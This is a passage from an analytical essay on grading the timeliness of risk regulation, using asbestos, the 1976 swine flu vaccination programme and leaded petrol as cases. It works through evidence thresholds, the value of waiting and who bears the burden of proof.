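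A ban on new asbestos would not have ended exposure, because the old asbestos would have stayed in buildings. Gee and Greenberg begin their chapter with a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital, where he trained and worked for four years between 1966 and 1973. If Britain had banned new asbestos in 1965, that insulation would still have been there.

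The end date of 1993 also needs care, because the Netherlands restricted asbestos gradually. The contents of IPLO's *Asbest in kaart*, a Dutch history of asbestos use, list a series of tightening restrictions between 1980 and 1993. In Belgium, use had already dropped 45% from its peak when the first specific rules arrived in 1978. Dividing 34,000 victims by 28 years gives about 1,200 for each year of delay, but that average is misleading because delay in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when use was climbing, led to far more deaths than delay in the late 1980s.

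A ban in 1965 would also have cost more than one in 1993. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s, but other uses had no ready replacement. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that outlawing asbestos in all circumstances would be "ludicrous" because asbestos saved lives, chiefly from fire. The journal grossly underestimated the deaths from asbestos and offered little evidence that it was irreplaceable. Still, the 41 billion guilders consist of avoided building and compensation costs, and a full account would subtract the cost of any fires and more expensive materials that resulted from an early ban.

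The Dutch estimate of 34,000 lives saved is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that all new exposure ended in 1965, which no government could have arranged. A fairer comparison would be a ban on blue asbestos and strict limits on spraying and stripping in the late 1960s, since Wagner's evidence came from a blue asbestos region and Sweden took similar steps by 1973. These measures would have saved fewer people, but very probably still thousands.

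### Verdicts on the British response

The response was badly late by the outcome standard. Asbestos deaths in Britain were still rising in the 1990s, and many of them came from exposure after 1930. The response was badly late even if the Dutch estimate is several times too high.

By the decision standard, the grade depends on the disease. Officials could not have known about mesothelioma before the late 1950s, so no one should blame the ministers of 1931 for it. For asbestosis, the 1931 rules were prompt if the government could not have learned sooner what Merewether and Price told it. But it probably could have, since a survey after 1906 would have moved the sufficiency date to about 1910, making the rules about twenty years late. For lung cancer and for the insulation trades, the response was roughly two or three decades late by any standard of proof lower than the criminal one.

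The process standard gives the harshest result, and the one that depends least on hindsight. In 1906 an official inquiry heard of nine deaths in one workroom and did not investigate them. The rules stood almost unchanged for the 38 years before officials set a new limit in 1969. During that time Doll, Wagner and Selikoff published their findings on asbestos and cancer, and inspectors hardly enforced the existing rules. When officials set the new limit, they left out cancers that medical journals had reported at least nine years earlier.

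## How much evidence should have been enough

The estimates of how late the response to asbestos came used the balance of evidence as their standard, roughly a probability of harm above 50%. Nothing about asbestos makes 50% the right threshold. Fitting an extractor fan makes sense on much weaker evidence than banning a mineral, because an unnecessary fan costs little. The threshold has to depend on how much harm would come from acting against a danger that isn't there and how much from leaving a real one alone.

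Suppose a government can take a step that costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, it will cause a loss L, and the step will prevent a share e of that loss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. A government that acts pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the step can't prevent. Acting is better when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which rearranges to:

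p > C ÷ (e × L)

The right-hand side is how probable the danger must be to justify action. A threshold of 50% suits only a step that costs half of what it would save if the danger were real. Ventilating the British asbestos mills probably cost much less than that, so choosing 1930 as the date when the evidence became sufficient was lenient towards the government.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

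In January 1976 a type of flu virus that normally infects pigs spread among recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Ford agreed on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October, but officials stopped them on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because too many of them were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The pandemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count the programme as a regulatory false positive.

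Officials compared the $135 million with the cost of earlier pandemics. By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had worked perfectly and everyone had taken it, e would be 1, and the bar would be 135 ÷ 7,000, or 1.9%, for a pandemic like the one in 1957 and 3.5% for one like the one in 1968. If the losses are in the dollars of their own years, adjusting for inflation to 1976 roughly halves the first bar.

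*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for the next health secretary, reports the odds that officials had in mind. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, nobody at the meeting thought the chance of a pandemic negligible. Most members privately put it between 2% and 20%, according to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Even the lowest of these figures just clears the first bar. But the advisers gave them to interviewers after the pandemic had failed to appear, so they may have misremembered their earlier estimates.

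The simple bar doesn't account for people the vaccine would fail to protect or people who wouldn't take it. Health officials expected the vaccine to protect 70% to 90% of those who took it. They based this partly on earlier vaccines against the same type of flu, which had protected between 67% and 90%, according to Staats (1977), in *Swine Influenza Program*, a report by the head of Congress's audit office. The exception was in 1947, when the virus had changed and the vaccine protected only 9%. Sencer guessed that a cheaper scheme relying on ordinary doctors' visits would reach about half the population, and in August a Gallup poll found that 52% intended to have the injection. If half the population takes an 80% effective vaccine, e is about 0.4, assuming vaccinated people don't also protect others.

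Giving more weight to deaths lowers the bar for evidence. The totals for 1957 and 1968 count deaths mostly as lost work. Valuing each death at $1 million, a figure chosen here only for illustration, raises L to $77 billion for a pandemic like that of 1957 and to about $37 billion for one like that of 1968.

Vaccine injuries belong in C, because they happen whether or not the pandemic comes. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed the programme, and Hansen and Tickner put the indemnities at $83 million and the whole legal bill at about $100 million. That is $2.50 for each of the 40 million people vaccinated. At the same rate, the bill would have been $250 million if half the country, about 100 million people, had taken part. The government's advisers later estimated one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations. If the rate was one in 100,000 and the death rate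 matched that of the first reported cases, 100 million vaccinations would have killed about 56 people.

| What the grader counts | Pandemic like 1957 | Pandemic like 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost only, with a perfect vaccine that everyone takes | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| An 80% effective vaccine that half the population takes | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| The same, with each death valued at $1 million | 0.4% | 0.9% |
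| The same, with vaccine injuries added to the cost | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The last row is close to the first only by coincidence. Valuing each death at $100,000 changes the last row to 7% and 14%, in the middle of the advisers' range. Counting the lawsuits but adding nothing for flu deaths gives 14% and 25%, and nearly all the advisers' odds are below 25%.

Under the decision standard, the grader also has to ask how much of the injury cost was foreseeable. Nobody in March 1976 could have given a rate for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and Staats reports an official's view that only the programme's own intensive surveillance detected it. But officials had good reason to expect some injuries. In January, before the outbreak, CDC staff had asked for a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines, and in April an insurer told one manufacturer that it would not cover swine flu claims. A fair allowance for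 March therefore lies between the last two rows.

People at the time could do this arithmetic. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts on the likelihood and severity of an epidemic and estimated that one could cost over $6 billion. They assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic, and a cost per person of 50 cents to buy the vaccine and another 50 cents to give it. Under these assumptions, offering it to everyone did not yield the greatest net benefit. A programme for people aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% accepted. A poll in early October found that 57% still intended to have the injection, so on their figures the programme was close to breaking even.

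Their paper appeared on 30 September, the day before the first injections. That is too late to count in judging Ford's decision in March, but early enough to count in judging the decision to go ahead. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a defence of the program by two of the officials who ran it, points out a weakness in the age limit. Doctors now think that young children do much to spread flu, so leaving them out would have protected adults less than it seemed.

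### The value of waiting

The bar so far applies when a government must act now or never. Often it can instead wait, learn more, and act later if the danger proves real. Let B be the benefit of acting now if the danger is real (e × L in the earlier notation), and let d be the share of B lost by waiting. Assume that waiting reveals the truth and that acting late is still worth its cost.

- Acting now is worth pB − C.
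- Waiting is worth p((1 − d)B − C), because the government pays only if the danger is real.

Setting the first at least equal to the second gives:

p ≥ C ÷ (C + dB)

Waiting saves the cost of acting, C, if there is no danger, and loses a fraction d of the benefit of acting, B, if there is. Acting immediately is justified when the probability of danger is above the threshold where the expected saving equals the expected loss, which is C ÷ (C + dB). If C = 1, B = 50 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. Without the option of waiting, it would be C ÷ B, or 2%. If waiting loses half the benefit, the threshold drops to about 4%. If waiting loses 98%, the benefit of acting late only equals its cost, and the threshold is back at 2%.

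Waiting does not necessarily reveal how serious a risk is. After the 1906 inquiry, British officials waited for years to act on asbestos without properly counting the sick. Such a delay has no value because nobody knows more at the end of it. Anyone judging a government's response afterward should credit it for waiting only if somebody used the time to study the risk.

In 1976 the government could have waited by making the vaccine and keeping it in refrigerators until swine flu appeared again. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, favoured this on 10 March. He wanted to be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million people. He asked what evidence would make the government switch from preparing injections to stockpiling, but nobody answered him. CDC staff had discussed and rejected the idea the day before. Alexander raised it again in May,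 as did Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended a policy of "wait and see" in response to the same outbreak (Dehner 2010, *WHO Knows Best*).

Stockpiling the vaccine would still have cost money. *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977), also from GAO, divides the $135 million into $100 million for vaccine, $26 million for the states and $9 million for administration and other costs. Holding the vaccine back could have avoided only the last two items, which total $35 million, and any injuries from vaccination. The bars below compare vaccinating people at once with holding vaccine the government has already bought. They assume a pandemic like that of 1957, an e of 0.4, and nothing added for deaths, so B is $2.8 billion.

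| What waiting could save | Bar if waiting loses 10% of the benefit | Bar if waiting loses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million for giving the vaccine | 11% | 2.4% |
| $285 million, with vaccine injuries included | 50% | 17% |

Adding $1 million for each death brings the second row down to 10% and 2.2%.

The threshold for buying the vaccine is lower. If waiting loses 10% of the benefit and the grader counts injuries, buying $100 million of vaccine to hold in reserve is better than doing nothing at any probability above about 4.5%, and it is the best of the three choices up to 50%. If waiting loses half the benefit, stockpiling is the best choice only between 9% and 17%.

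So the case for a stockpile depends heavily on d, and the two sides disagreed about it. CDC staff thought that waiting would lose nearly all of the vaccine's benefit. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, flu could cross a city in that time, and air travel would carry it round the country. Experience in 1957 gave this view some support, because doctors had administered only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) has since made a similar point about modern vaccines, which do little good if they arrive after many people have caught the disease.

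Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that, given the vaccine, they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. Alexander thought that if flu hit Denver, officials could still immunise Seattle, because everyone would move fast. The programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks with no visible danger to hurry them. More people would also have come forward after an outbreak, which would have offset some of the loss from delay. A d of about a half is a reasonable guess for a stockpile already in state warehouses, but nobody at the time publicly estimated it.

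Sencer's memo to his superiors combined manufacture and injection in one "go or no go" decision. The urgent deadline applied only to manufacture, because drug companies needed fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters that supplied them. In *Reflections*, their book's chapter on lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the two decisions at the outset. They suggest it could have made injections depend on a second outbreak of a stated size.

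Waiting would also have given officials more evidence. British researchers reported in July that the virus had made six volunteers only mildly or moderately ill and was unlikely to spread among people. A study from Kilbourne's own department at Mount Sinai in New York suggested that the virus had probably not picked up genes from a human strain. The researchers wrote that if a pandemic required such mixing, this virus was an "unlikely candidate" to cause the next one. They published in October, but Kilbourne had mentioned the work to several officials in June. Officials had reasonable doubts about both studies, and neither settled the matter. Still, p fell over the summer, and the programme had stated no threshold for it.

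Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that mass immunisation was the wrong decision. That is fair for the decision to manufacture the vaccine, since most of the probabilities the advisers gave justified it under most of the assumptions above. Injecting 40 million people in the autumn, when there had been no second outbreak, is much harder to defend. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin immunisation "worthy of serious question and debate".

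### Irreversible choices and unequal errors

The economics behind the waiting formula dates from 1974, when two papers independently reached similar conclusions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a landowner who can build on wild land now or later. Building is irreversible, but waiting keeps both choices open. They showed that if more information is coming, the owner should demand a higher expected return before building, even if the owner isn't averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

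Both papers are often cited as arguments for precaution, because in their examples the irreversible step damages the environment. But Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has pointed out that environmental regulation can be irreversible too. If a power company installs expensive filters and the pollution proves harmless, it can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait. Pollution that stays in the air or soil can't be taken back either, which is a reason to act early. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so analysts have to estimate both.

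The two effects appear in the formula as C and d. C, the cost that waiting could avoid, was large in 1976 because an injection can't be undone, while refrigerated vaccine can still be used later. For asbestos, d is high because fibres breathed in during the delay stay in the lungs. This is why waiting two years for a proper study was defensible in 1928 but waiting decades was not.

In a 1978 article on toxic chemicals, Talbot Page treated each substance as either dangerous or safe, so a regulator could make one of two mistakes, restricting a safe chemical (a false positive) or missing a dangerous one (a false negative). He aimed to balance the harm from the two. If a false negative does fifty times as much harm as a false positive, a rule that requires strong proof before every restriction will do more harm than good.

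In an interview for *The Swine Flu Affair*, Reuel Stallones, a public health dean on the advisory committee, counted only one of the two possible errors. He explained the decision with a four-cell table that crossed programme or no programme with pandemic or no pandemic. In his view, the public's health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. If an unnecessary programme does no harm, any possibility of a pandemic is enough to justify one. But the people with Guillain-Barré syndrome belonged in the cell with a programme and no pandemic, which he counted as harmless.

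Page's two categories are too crude for many real decisions. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* objects that chemicals vary in potency and that regulators usually choose how strict to be, rather than whether to act at all. The first cuts in exposure tend to be cheap and the last ones expensive, so a limit is easier to justify than a ban. If a limit is about right, a small error in setting it causes little net loss, because the extra harm and the saved expense roughly cancel out. The National Academies add that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change. A grader can calculate the bar separately for each step. British asbestos rules then have one bar for fans, a higher one for strict dust limits and the highest for a ban, each with its own sufficiency date.

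### Objections to using a bar at all

Many officials think nobody can honestly put a probability on a new danger. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, were proud of refusing to give Ford a number. Some of the scientists who advised them thought it unprofessional to express a judgement they couldn't call scientific, especially in front of laymen. Three pandemics on record are indeed little evidence for a forecast.

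But a decision implies a probability even when the people making it refuse to give a number. Anyone who spends $135 million to avoid a loss of $7 billion is acting as if the chance of that loss is above 1.9%, unless other benefits justify the expense. Refusing to state the number only makes that judgement hard to check. As a result, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, Ford heard in March that a pandemic was possible and in July that it was still possible, so he had no reason to change course.

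A grader rarely needs an exact figure for p. If all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the bar, the verdict is the same whichever one the grader uses. If they fall on both sides, the verdict should be that reasonable officials could have decided either way. When people refuse to give even a range, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking them Alexander's question: what evidence would change your mind, and what would you do then?

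In cases of real ignorance, no one can assign a useful probability to the harm, because nobody has thought of it. Staats reports that health officials thought a study of the vaccine's long-term effects would probably not be feasible, because no one knew what to look for. Until someone raises the possibility, there is also no warning date, and any fair criticism would be that nobody was looking for the harm.

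A related dispute is about who should decide how much evidence is enough. Some philosophers argue that scientists have a duty to demand more or less evidence depending on how bad a mistake would be. MacGillivray, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, replies that scientists should estimate the risk as accurately as they can and leave the weighing of social consequences to an explicit decision analysis, since nobody elected them to do it. The philosophers answer that scientists can't avoid such choices, because they have to pick models and interpret unclear data before they have any estimate to report. MacGillivray's remedy is to run several models, show how much the results differ, and use the whole range in the decision analysis. His position is more useful to a grader, because a scientist who quietly raises p out of fear of the danger has already counted L, and the formula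 then counts it again.

The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. In 1976 a vaccination programme meant to protect everyone left perhaps a few hundred of the 40 million people who were vaccinated with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Asbestos made mill workers ill, while the mill owners saved money on ventilation. An evidence threshold based on totals can justify either arrangement.

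Compensation is a partial answer. In January 1976 CDC staff proposed a compensation law on the grounds that vaccination protects the community, so the community owes something to anyone injured by a vaccine. A staff member in the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Compensation moves the cost of injuries to the people who benefit from vaccination and includes it in C, where officials can see it. But it can't repay someone who has died, so a grader should list the main winners and losers alongside the totals. The list should include indirect losers. In December 1976, for example, a CDC official blamed the programme for a sharp rise in measles, saying it had taken resources from other work.

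Catastrophes cause a different problem. The 1918 pandemic killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans, as Sencer noted in his memo. The same rate in 1976 would have meant about 850,000 deaths. At $1 million per death, and with injuries included in the cost, the probability needed to justify acting falls to about 0.13%, or one chance in 770. If the possible loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies acting, which is the same result the strong precautionary principle gives. But a grader can't simply leave out the worst case. Fabius Maximus (2016), a blog summarising research on pandemic costs, gives an estimate that about 95% of the expected cost comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people worldwide.

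Multiplying the probability of any pandemic by the loss from the worst one overstates the expected loss. Each outcome needs its own probability, so the test becomes whether C is less than e × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …). Most of the advisers in 1976 expected at worst something fairly mild, and none expected an exact repeat of 1918, because doctors by then had antibiotics. If they had given a 10% chance to a pandemic like that of 1968 and 0.1% to one like that of 1918, the second would have added about a quarter to the expected loss. Most of the expected loss would still have come from the milder pandemic.

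Sunstein grants that a small chance of disaster can justify heavy spending, as it does with terrorism. But he warns against "probability neglect", in which people focus on a terrible outcome and ignore how likely it is. The response can also risk a catastrophe of its own. Alexander's worry about vaccinating 200 million people was about an unlikely disaster that the vaccine might cause. If a verdict depends entirely on whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and nobody can tell which, the grader should say so and not call the response early or late.

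### What a grader should report

A verdict based on an evidence threshold is only as good as its inputs, so a grader has to publish each input with a source that the decision-maker could have used at the time. The inputs for the swine flu programme are listed below.

| Quantity | Value | Who had it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability of a pandemic | 2% to 20% | Advisers, privately, in March 1976 |
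| C, cost of acting | $135 million, plus an allowance for injuries | Sencer's memo in March; records of past reactions, which officials reviewed in June |
| L, loss if the danger is real | $3.9 billion to $7 billion, plus the value of deaths | Records of 1957 and 1968; Schoenbaum and colleagues in September |
| e, share of the loss prevented | About 0.4 | Earlier vaccine trials; Sencer's guess in March and the August poll |
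| d, share of the benefit lost by waiting | Uncertain; nearly all, on CDC's view | CDC staff discussions in March and a staff study in May |

The grader should then change one input at a time, within the range that people disputed, and report how far the sufficiency date moves. Someone who only wants to check whether a verdict is robust can start with the inputs that change the bar most. Here those are the value placed on a death and the cost of injuries, each of which can change the bar by a factor of three or more.

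For asbestosis, lowering the bar from 50% to reasonable grounds for concern moves the date when there was enough evidence from 1930 to 1911. For swine flu, the date for making the vaccine stays March 1976 for most of the values above. The date for injecting people ranges from March 1976, if waiting would have lost nearly everything, to never, if stockpiling the vaccine would have worked nearly as well.

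## Who had to prove what: the case of leaded fuel

The swine flu calculation used evidence that public bodies had gathered. With leaded petrol, the companies selling the product paid for almost all the research for forty years, and they persuaded officials that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted it. A grader who reads only the studies published at the time will find little evidence of danger to the public until the 1960s, and has to ask why.

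### A study that officials turned down

Engineers in the 1910s knew they could get more work out of petrol by squeezing the fuel and air harder before the spark, but the mixture then burned too fast and the engine "knocked". According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, researchers at General Motors tried the lead compound tetraethyl lead in a test engine on 9 December 1921, and the knocking stopped. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

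The warning came in October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that he feared lead dust would hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). A senior official at the service wanted it to run experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the industry, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded fuel, replied that the company had considered the question seriously but that "no actual experimental data has been taken".

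General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve any paper before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale who had turned down an earlier offer from General Motors to study the additive, called for an unbiased investigation.

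In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. At least six more men died at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the public was in no danger.

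The deaths were weaker evidence of danger on the streets than the newspapers supposed, because the workers had handled the concentrated liquid, while drivers and pedestrians would breathe lead from fuel that contained about one part of it in 1,300. The deaths showed that the makers could not be trusted to foresee the risks of their own product, but not how much lead from exhaust would harm a child.

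### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called industry, labour and medical experts to Washington on 20 May 1925. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told them that no federal law would let him stop the sale of leaded petrol even if it proved harmful. His service could investigate and inform the public, but it had left the first investigation to the Bureau of Mines because it had no money for one.

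Henderson roughly estimated people's exposure to lead from existing measurements of carbon monoxide in city streets. A car burning leaded petrol gave off about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide, so a man who spent ten hours in a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. One toxicologist estimated that a daily dose of 1 milligram would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, though he admitted that some would stick in the silencer. Even so, his estimate for the street was about half the poisonous dose, and exposure in garages was worse.

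Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wanted proof that the additive was harmless before it went back on sale. Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, wanted proof of harm instead. If the conference showed an actual danger to the public, he said, the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment", but nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinions".

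Kehoe and Aub also disagreed about how common lead was in people with no known exposure to it, a question that mattered for decades. Kehoe had found lead in the excreta of such people, and concluded that similar amounts in exposed men meant little. Aub had found lead in the bones of only seven of 26 patients who had lost a limb, and most of the seven turned out to have worked or lived with it. Kehoe was right that ordinary people carried lead, but he took this to mean that the lead was harmless. His own experiments should have made him careful about controls, because his unexposed animals had absorbed lead after staff stored returned cans of the concentrate in the same room.

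The industry suspended sales in May 1925, and a committee of seven scientists had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove cars or worked in garages where leaded petrol was in use. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if it was properly regulated. It also found that some of the men had stored a little lead in their bodies, warned that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for continued study. Sales resumed in June 1926. The government never paid for the follow-up, and Kehoe carried on the research at Ethyl's expense.

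### What the burden of proof decides

Kehoe's rule and Aub's differ only while nobody knows whether leaded petrol is dangerous. Under Kehoe's rule the petrol stays on sale in the meantime, so the seller gains nothing by finding out. Under Aub's, the seller must do the research before it can earn anything from the petrol.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, follows the historian Alan Loeb in arguing that Kehoe's promise could not hurt the company. If lead was harmless, the company would have been right, and if it was harmful, proving it would take a very long time because the company controlled most of the information.

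Aub's rule has a weakness too. J. F. Cole, defending leaded petrol in 1975, complained that people who wanted proof of safety never defined "proof", and that nobody can be certain any substance is absolutely safe. His complaint is fair when the demand for proof is open-ended, but a regulator can answer this objection by specifying the required tests in advance, as drug regulators do.

The waiting formula from the swine flu case helps to show what is wrong with Kehoe's rule. It assumed that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose instead that research will detect a real danger only with probability q, and that the government will never act if the research misses it. With C (cost), B (benefit) and d (share of the benefit lost by waiting) as before, acting now is better when:

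p ≥ C ÷ (B − q((1 − d)B − C))

With the earlier values of C = 1, B = 50 and d = 0.1, the bar is 17% if the research is certain to detect the danger, 3.6% if it has an even chance, and 2.2% if it has one chance in ten. The argument for waiting for more research is strong only when the research is likely to find the harm. After 1926, the manufacturer's medical adviser did the research on leaded fuel.

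### Forty years of one laboratory

General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl gave Kehoe a laboratory in Cincinnati, and the lead industry paid nearly all his salary. He later claimed that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe limits for lead. Critics said his control groups had been exposed to lead, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he also found lead in the people, their food and their utensils. He concluded that the body naturally takes in some lead and gets rid of it.

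A British committee heard from Kehoe and Cumming, who by then was recommending leaded petrol to health officials abroad. In 1930 it found no risk from the fuel, even to traffic policemen. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop describing the fuel as dangerous. The European Environment Agency describes both events in its chapter on leaded petrol.

The medical press was also less independent than it looked. An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1925 had cited evidence of "complete safety". Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was a state health official and a paid consultant to Ethyl. In a private letter a week before the conference, he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Rosner (2026) notes in *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* that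 the journal's editors learned of his role only sixty years later.

### Patterson's lead and Needleman's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. Patterson had dated the earth by measuring lead in rocks, and had found that lead from the modern world contaminated almost every sample. In a 1965 paper he estimated that the air in American cities contained about 2,000 times as much lead as it had before industry, and that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their preindustrial ancestors. Kehoe's "normal" level was only typical. His control subjects had been exposed too, so comparing other people with them would hide part of any harm.

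Kehoe refereed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson later lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

Patterson had measured exposure. He thought that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" (quoted in Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*), but he had no study of patients to prove it. His paper removed the main reason for thinking that ordinary amounts of lead were safe. That should have made anyone think harm was more likely, but it did not prove harm.

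Herbert Needleman supplied direct evidence in 1979. A blood test shows only recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it for years. He and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth to 100 with low levels. None had obvious lead poisoning, yet the high-lead group scored several points lower on an intelligence test. Industry called the difference small, but lowering the average by five points roughly doubles the number of children with severe learning difficulties and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones.

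A single comparison of this kind can't account for every difference between the children's homes. The finding became much more secure in 2005, when Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed children over time. A rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, and a further rise of 10 micrograms with a smaller loss.

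### The phase-down

General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new limits on air pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so new cars would need unleaded petrol whatever doctors concluded about lead's effects on health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate health rule in case engineers found a converter that could tolerate lead.

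The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule to reduce lead in gasoline on 23 February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, EPA staff believed the Clean Air Act let them regulate without irrefutable evidence of harm, but they struggled to find scientists who would support them in public. The final rule, issued in December 1973, aimed to cut lead to 0.5 grams per gallon within five years. The agency estimated that this would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement claimed it would waste a million barrels a day.

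Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a court struck down the regulation as arbitrary. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision because Congress had written a "precautionary statute" that called for regulating before harm occurred. The judges held that the law no longer required critics to meet Kehoe's rule, and did not find that the critics had met it.

Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by about half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. This was strong evidence that petrol was a major source. In 1985 the agency's economists, Joel Schwartz and colleagues, published *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, on a further cut from 1.1 to 0.1 grams per leaded gallon. Their estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars, were:

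| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Children's health and special schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure and its effects | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Less engine maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** (rounded) |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |

Three-quarters of the benefit came from lower blood pressure, where the evidence was newest and most open to dispute. Without it, the net gain is still about $1.3 billion. Motorists' savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion, so on these figures the cut would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless.

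Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Grading 1925

Everyone at the conference knew that lead was a cumulative poison, and doctors had described children poisoned by lead paint, but nobody had evidence of harm from exhaust. The experts disagreed, so a fair range for the probability of serious harm to the public was wide and included figures well above 10%.

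A study feasible at the time could have found much more, though not everything. Needleman's work depended on chemical and statistical methods that nobody had in 1925, and a study of schoolchildren then would probably have missed a loss of a few IQ points. But Aub could have repeated his tests on bone every few years, and the government could have followed the 252 men for a decade. New York City kept its ban for over three years, so researchers could have compared it with cities that sold the fuel. Any of these might have shown whether lead was building up in people.

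The industry also had more choice than it admitted. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised it for burning cleanly without knock. At the 1925 conference Charles Kettering, the president of Ethyl, said alcohols and aromatic compounds such as benzene allowed high compression. A month earlier he and Midgley had called tetraethyl lead the only material available. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the company chose lead over other viable options. A few days before the conference, the government printed a report on the use of alcohol blends in about two dozen countries but did not release it.

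These substitutes had drawbacks. Midgley put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon and thought that benzene from coal could supply only a fifth of the fuel. Doctors later found that benzene causes cancer. A 20% blend in the 15 billion gallons that Aub mentioned would have needed 3 billion gallons of alcohol a year. But the country could also have waited. Most cars on the road had engines built for ordinary petrol, and sales of leaded petrol had already stopped. Keeping them stopped for several more years would have sacrificed some fuel efficiency and delayed more powerful engines. The available evidence was enough to justify a longer suspension, though not a permanent ban.

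### Grading the early 1970s

By 1972 officials had Patterson's measurements and laboratory evidence that lead interfered with blood production at levels above about 40 micrograms per decilitre. They had few published studies of children with lower levels. A better study was clearly feasible, since Needleman published one seven years later, but the federal government had only begun to pay for substantial research on lead in children in 1970.

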